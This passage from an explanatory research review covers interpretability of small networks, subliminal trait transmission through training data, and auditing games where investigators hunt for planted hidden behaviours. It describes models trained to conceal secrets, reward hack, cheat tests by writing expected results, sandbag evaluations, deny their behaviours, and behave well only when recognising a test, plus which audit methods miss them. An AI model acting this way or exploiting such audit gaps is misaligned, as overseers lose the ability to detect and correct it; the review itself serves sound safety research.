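If the two numbers are directly opposite each other, as 10 and 4 are on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The centre lies on the line for every answer, so the Pizza algorithm can't determine the right one from it. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when they let it use three.

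In the network identified as Pizza, the score for the right answer depended heavily on the distance between the two numbers. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The Clock network's scores depended little on distance. The main design difference was that the Clock network's attention could vary with the input, which provides a way of multiplying, while the Pizza network's attention was constant. Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel or used something more complicated.

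An investigator who sees only the chosen answers can't distinguish a Clock network from a Pizza network if both always answer correctly. If she also sees the scores, she can distinguish the networks without looking inside them, provided she knows what pattern to look for. Researchers learned what to look for largely by studying how the networks represented numbers internally.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to break a modular sum into smaller ones. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, for example, you can add their remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Dividing by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and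 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The answer is 1, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases.

This exact method doesn't work for 59, which is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron, a single unit of the network, responds to a group of numbers that are close together in one of the circular orders and include the right answer. Neurons that use other orders respond to other groups, and the right answer is the number that the groups have in common. This account predicts that the number of orders a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number at which counting restarts, so a network needs few orders even when that number is large. The researchers' measurements of Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks fit this prediction well.

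The two papers agree about much of what the networks do, but they count algorithms differently. McCracken and colleagues point out that programmers call a search procedure one algorithm even when different versions of it store data differently. At that level of description, the networks may well be using the same algorithm. But only the more detailed description predicts that a Pizza network will give the right answer a lower score for 10 + 3 than for 0 + 1. An investigator who needs to know which sums are most likely to go wrong should therefore keep the distinction.

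### A preference hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is the hardest case for output-only analysis, because people can read every output and still miss how training on those outputs will affect another model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a student, a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.

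GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction didn't have this effect. Cloud and colleagues also found that preferences could pass through computer code. Harmful tendencies could pass through written reasoning, and through numbers even after the researchers had removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

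The researchers tried to find the traits in the data by reading it and by asking language models to classify it, but neither method worked reliably. When they put the number lists in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, it didn't pick up the preference for owls. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a coded message about owls that any capable reader could work out.

The effect depended on how the two models were related. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the preference to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a student based on Qwen2.5, an open model from another company. The preference did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to both models having started training from the same initial weights.

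Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs. The student's step can't move it away from the teacher's goal and will usually move it closer, even if the inputs have nothing to do with that goal.

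Two models can return the same number but differ in their preferences. Suppose a model has only two weights, *u* and *v*, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is *u*, and it returns the number *u* + *v*. Training a teacher with this design to prefer owls raises *u* to 1, so the teacher returns 1. A student with the same design and starting weights then learns to return 1 as well. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises each of them to 0.5, and the student's preference for owls is half as strong as the teacher's. A student with a different design, in which the preference depended on a third weight, could learn to return the same number without acquiring the preference.

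In practice, students take many training steps and learn from numbers sampled from the teacher, not from its full set of probabilities, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the owl experiment will work. However, Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained a student on images of random noise to match teacher outputs that didn't stand for digits. The student then identified more than half of the digits in a standard test, though its training data contained no images of digits.

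Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile in openly available models. LoRA trains a model further by leaving its original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them, whose possible complexity is set by a number called the rank. With Qwen2.5, a preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weaker at higher or lower ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

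Whether the student showed its teacher's preference also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. When asked about its preferences, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of replies with that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. A tester who used Qwen's usual prompt would have concluded that the training had no effect.

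These results show that subliminal learning passes on traits less reliably than the first experiments suggested, but the claim that it is only an artefact of LoRA is too strong. The effect was most reliable in OpenAI's models, and the company doesn't disclose how its service trains them. The theorem also doesn't depend on LoRA. The evidence from Nief and colleagues is strong for the open models and animal preferences they tested.

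The numbers do carry a signal, but detecting it requires a suitable model. Nief and colleagues describe work by Simon Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the preference is transmitted through the few positions where the teacher produced a different digit from the one the student would have produced. When they left these positions out of the training, the effect disappeared. An investigator who has only the lists can't find these positions, but if she also has a copy of the base model, she can train it on the lists and question it without examining its weights. She would still have to ask about the right trait and use the right system prompt.

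### Several explanations of the same network

Looking inside a network doesn't always show which process produced its outputs, because the evidence there can also fit more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) studied networks that compute simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were small enough for Méloux and colleagues to list every candidate explanation, and many of the explanations met the standards that interpretability researchers commonly use.

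One common approach is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces a behaviour on its own, and work out what it does. Suppose a network contains two separate circuits that each detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The first checks that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. The second checks whether the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first. A researcher who stops after finding one circuit will have an explanation that passes the test of reproducing the behaviour, but a colleague who finds the other will have a different explanation that also passes.

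In this example, requiring an account of the whole network would help, because it would include both circuits. Some ambiguity would remain, because Méloux and colleagues also found that a single circuit can have several interpretations. Some of these differences may be harmless. If a unit has a high value whenever at least one input is on, one researcher may say that a high value indicates "at least one", and another that a low value indicates "neither". Both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

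The other approach is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents a general theory of how to do this, partly to prevent researchers from giving explanations unrelated to a network's internal workings. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, such as the digit to carry in a sum. She then looks for a map that translates the network's intermediate values into those variables. To test it, she changes a variable in the algorithm, uses the map to make the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether the network's output changes in the same way as the algorithm's.

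Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if the researcher can make the map as complicated as she likes. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, she can then map any network to any algorithm. Suppose she wants to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. The intermediate values probably contain enough information to recover both numbers. A sufficiently powerful map could do so, carry the 1 itself and label the result as the network's "carry" variable. It could also translate a change in that variable into whatever intermediate values produce the required answer, so the test would succeed even though the map had done the carrying.

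Sutter and colleagues showed this using language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". The models couldn't do the task, yet the complicated maps matched them perfectly to an algorithm that can.

Most researchers avoid the problem by using linear maps, which calculate each variable as a weighted sum of intermediate values and are too simple to do much of the computation themselves. But this restriction relies on the hypothesis that networks store information in a form that linear maps can extract, and researchers may miss any information stored differently. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers who relax the restriction have no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow. This resembles Moore's problem, in which the experimenter can identify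 the machine only if she knows a limit on its number of states.

### Which claims survive

None of these results affects a claim about the output itself. If a Lean proof is valid, it is valid whichever model returned it, and a list of three-digit numbers contains only numbers even if the teacher model that generated it had a preference for owls. But reading the list can't establish that it is safe to train on, because that depends on how it will affect another model. Outputs can also support a claim about how often a model does something, if the sample is large enough and resembles later use. The claim that a model never does something needs more support than a sample can provide, such as a proof about the model or a filter that blocks the behaviour.

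It is easier to rule out a process from outputs than to confirm one. Shieber's calculation rules out a complete table, and GPT-4's trouble with improbable messages showed that it wasn't simply shifting each letter, but many other processes remain possible in both cases. A researcher who claims to have identified the process from the outputs has to assume something about the alternatives, usually that the simplest is the most likely.

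Internal analysis can tell us more than outputs alone, although it also requires assumptions. An account of what happens inside a network must fit both the outputs and the internal evidence, so looking inside can rule out accounts but can't add any. It can also provide information that outputs can't, such as the size of a machine's memory. Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't invalidate the results of interventions. Lindsey and colleagues altered values inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento, which showed that those values influence the answer, however we describe the algorithm.

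The claim that a network uses one particular algorithm and no other is much harder to defend. A researcher who makes it should say what kind of map she allowed and how much of the network her account covers. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique, and that it may be enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. By that standard, it doesn't matter whether a unit is labelled "at least one" or "neither", but it does matter whether the algorithm is Clock or Pizza, because the two predict different scores for the same sum.

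## Whether access to the inside improves what investigators find

If a good explanation lets people predict and control what a model does, investigators who can look inside a model should do better at both. Researchers have begun to test this by giving investigators, usually AI agents, the same question about the same model with and without access to its internals. The results so far are mixed and depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model.

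### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside auditors need to see more than a system's outputs. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and intermediate values, and lets the auditor train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer made the system, such as the training data, the code and the results of internal tests. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the leading companies' models had relied mainly on black-box access.

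In a black-box audit, the auditor has to guess which inputs matter. A company that knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also can't study the model separately from any filters the company has placed around it. With access to the weights, she can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most. She can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

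Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to users' political views. Black-box tests can show only that it didn't pander in the conversations she tried. If a probe could not predict whether the user was conservative or liberal from the model's intermediate values, she would have stronger evidence that the chatbot never does. This is right in principle, but a model that understands a sentence about someone's politics will probably represent those politics somewhere. The probe would then succeed, and she still wouldn't know whether the model used the information to pander.

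*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and emphasises that the same tests work on any model and show how the system would behave in practice. However, these tests can miss behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger, such as the year in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, if the auditor never tries that trigger.

An auditor with white-box access can also run every black-box test, so in principle she can find at least as much as an auditor without it. Whether she finds more in the time available is an empirical question.

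### Internals or training data

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden trait, and investigators who haven't been told the trait try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

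The game showed that investigators can uncover a model's hidden objective. But four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, since the teams may also differ in skill, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can investigate the same model any number of times.

The benefit of internal access can also be hard to separate from that of access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and had dozens of other odd habits. The investigator had to find the single motivation behind them all. In earlier experiments, some interpretability tools had enabled investigators to win by helping them trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. Such a success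 depends on access to both the internals and the data. To measure the two benefits separately, researchers would have to compare investigators who have only the internals, only the data, both or neither.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, provides part of this comparison. It is trained to turn a model's intermediate values into written descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed without the training data. *AI Auditing With vs Without NLAs*, a second-hand account on the blog of the software vendor MindStudio, puts the success rate without the data at under 3% for agents that studied only behaviour and 12–15% for agents with the tool. If these figures are right, the tool made success at least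 four times as likely, but agents using it still failed at least 85% of the time.

### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that internal methods did worse than output-based ones. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third gave advice that assumed the user was a man or a woman. The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret.

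In the first test, the auditor saw the model's reply to an ordinary request. In some trials it also received a reading of the model's internals, such as the words that the intermediate values most resembled. These readings significantly improved its guesses in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the model as it was before the secret training, and these didn't help, except with the encoded instruction, which that model could already decode to some extent. The improvement therefore came mostly from what the model had learned in the secret training.

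In the second test, the auditor saw the model's replies to direct questions about the secret, which were mostly refusals. Internal readings again helped with the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but two output-based methods worked much better. In one, the auditor wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. In the other, the model had to write the user's next message. Both succeeded over 90% of the time in these two settings. Hardly anything worked for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so its intermediate values may contain no trace of the secret.

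The two successful methods count as black-box because they involve only text, but they can't be used through an ordinary chat window. An outside auditor could use them only if the company let her write part of the model's side of the conversation or have the model generate the user's side.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a different result for models that deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. One team trained the models and another tried to identify them. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts failed to expose some of the underperforming models. Probes for deception did considerably better and correctly flagged one such model on many tasks. However, they also raised false alarms on models that the first team had trained to behave oddly in harmless ways, and the investigators couldn't tell which alarms to trust. The results may differ from Cywiński and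 colleagues' because a model that knows a secret can be induced to state it, whereas a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two kinds of method on a larger scale. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all.

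The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by giving the model the beginnings of ordinary texts, without the usual chat format, and collecting what it wrote next. The two methods that had worked best for Cywiński and colleagues reached 51.6% and 53.2%. In all three methods, a helper model generated a wide range of inputs. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the three methods did no better than chat.

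None of the internal tools matched these results, and their effect depended on how the model had been trained.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of suitable replies | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples of suitable replies | Almost none |
| Documents | Examples, with confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
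| Conversations | Examples, with confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

The performance of the output-based tools also depended on how the models were trained. On the models in the last row, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. The 58.0% is an average that includes 86.6% on the models in the first row. That figure may be so high because those models had learned from documents and the tool prompted them to continue a document.

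Extra information made the agent less successful. One internal tool altered the model's intermediate values in a direction associated with honesty, which lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A tool found features in that model related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

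The agent was partly responsible for these failures, so the figures may underestimate what a better investigator could learn from the same tools. The internal tools revealed some behaviours that chat missed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that answers questions about intermediate values. But it also found it in 15 runs with each of two of the output-based tools.

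### When a model's explanation is missing or false

A comparison can make internal tools look better than they are if the investigators without them have not asked the right questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder, and they prove a limit on what an internal tool can add. Let *D* be the questions and answers that the investigator has seen, *V* the model's explanation of its answers, and *W* the tool's reading of its internals. The investigator has to predict *Y*, the model's answer to a new question *X*. If Acc is the accuracy of the best possible prediction from the information in brackets, then

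0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The quantity *I* measures how much information the reading adds about the new answer beyond what the investigator can work out from everything else. If it adds nothing, *I* is 0 and the tool can't improve the best prediction. If *I* is 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the tool can add at most 5 percentage points to that prediction's accuracy. This limit applies only to ideal investigators, because a real one may overlook something in the answers that the tool makes obvious.

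To control what the outputs revealed, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model received ten facts about a case and followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain it. The investigator, a pair of language models, saw ten decisions and predicted 90 others.

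| Information given to the investigator | Correct explanation | No explanation training | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Ten decisions and circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Reading the model's explanation worked at least as well as any internal method when the explanation was correct. Otherwise, relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision, worked best. Its advantage was even larger in identifying which facts the rule used. On a scale where 100% means naming all the right facts and no others, it scored 78.4% for models without explanation training, compared with 61.6% for the ten decisions alone.

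Most of the other internal methods, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable improvement. One widely used method gave each fact a score that depended mostly on which fact it was, and hardly at all on whether the rule used it. It could detect that the model had represented the car's colour, but not whether the rule used the colour.

Relevance patching had an advantage of about ten points when the investigator saw only three decisions, and the advantage shrank as the investigator saw more. More outputs could therefore replace some of the benefit of internal access. The investigator also could not choose which cases it saw. An investigator that could change one fact at a time and check whether the decision changed might identify many of the relevant facts without an internal tool.

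### Trying simple methods first

In late 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had been trying to reverse-engineer models, announced a change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now recommends choosing a task that shows whether a method is useful, starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and introducing more complicated ones only after those have failed. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested. In that work, adding a fixed pattern to the model's intermediate values worked better than more complex methods.

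This argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access, because the DeepMind team's list of simple methods also includes probes and steering (altering a model's intermediate values to change its behaviour), which both require access to the internals. The disagreement is more about what to do with that access, and here the experimental results support the DeepMind team's position. In Zhong and colleagues' study, even a basic measurement of how sensitive the decision was to each fact did better than circuit tracing, a much more elaborate method. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding differences in behaviour between two models. A language model that described the differences in ordinary language did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

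A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can rarely say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. This is a reasonable defence of ambitious research, but it gives an auditor no reason to rely on methods that have not yet proved useful.

### What planted traits leave open

In all these games, the researchers could calculate success rates only because they had planted the right answer and therefore knew it. But planting a trait can leave traces that a naturally acquired trait would not. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model almost entirely on material related to the secret. The secret then affected the models' intermediate values so strongly that internal methods looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They fixed this by adding ten times as much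 unrelated conversation to the training.

The bias can also favour output-based methods. A model trained not to reveal a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing the user's lines, as Cywiński and colleagues' models did. If a trait developed throughout a model's training, the model might not conceal it with such an obvious gap. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the way researchers train a model with a planted trait strongly affects how easily they can interpret it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the benefit of internal tools also varies with the trait. All three tools it tested helped an agent discover a planted racial bias, but one of them, steering, made a planted age bias harder to find.

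Investigators in these games also know that there is something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent could make ten guesses, with no penalty for the nine or more that were wrong. A real auditor may be examining a model with no hidden trait, so she needs to know how often a method raises false alarms. The sandbagging game suggests that false alarms are a serious problem for internal methods.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to real users rather than planting traits. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of a short random-number function as 2 to 9, when it was 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When an investigating agent renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. The names had apparently misled the model, and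 the agent discovered this by input-output testing alone.

Karvonen and colleagues collected 1,294 claims of this kind about the model, half true and half false before some final checks. Each claim was that a particular change to the prompt would greatly alter how often a behaviour occurred. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge each claim from the transcript, with or without one of three tools for reading intermediate values. None of the tools improved its judgements under any of the settings they tried. Several of the researchers had helped develop two of the tools, which makes the negative result more convincing.

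They suggest that planted traits are easier to read from the inside because they appear as something out of place, such as the concept of gold in a conversation that never mentions it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it is expected to appear among the intermediate values. The investigator still needs to know whether it caused the behaviour. The natural language autoencoder's written descriptions explicitly stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

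The study did not allow interventions on the model's internals, because these would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Its results therefore aren't evidence against the usefulness of interventions like the one that changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento. The study also covers only behaviours whose causes researchers can test by editing the prompt, where outside investigators need the least help.

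Some researchers value internal tools mainly as a source of ideas to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. One of the four causes was planning ahead in rhyming couplets, which Lindsey and colleagues had reported in 2025, so the models' training data may have included that answer. Even if a guess about planning were correct, a researcher would still need evidence that the model plans.

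Internal tools would be most valuable for questions that researchers can't settle by changing the prompt, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test and didn't say so. Anthropic has used them for this when assessing new models, though Karvonen and colleagues note that the company usually hedges about how far to trust the results. They consider their own result a bad sign for such cases, because if a tool adds nothing when researchers can check the answer, there is little reason to trust it when they can't. An auditor may still have to use such a tool if the outputs don't provide better evidence.
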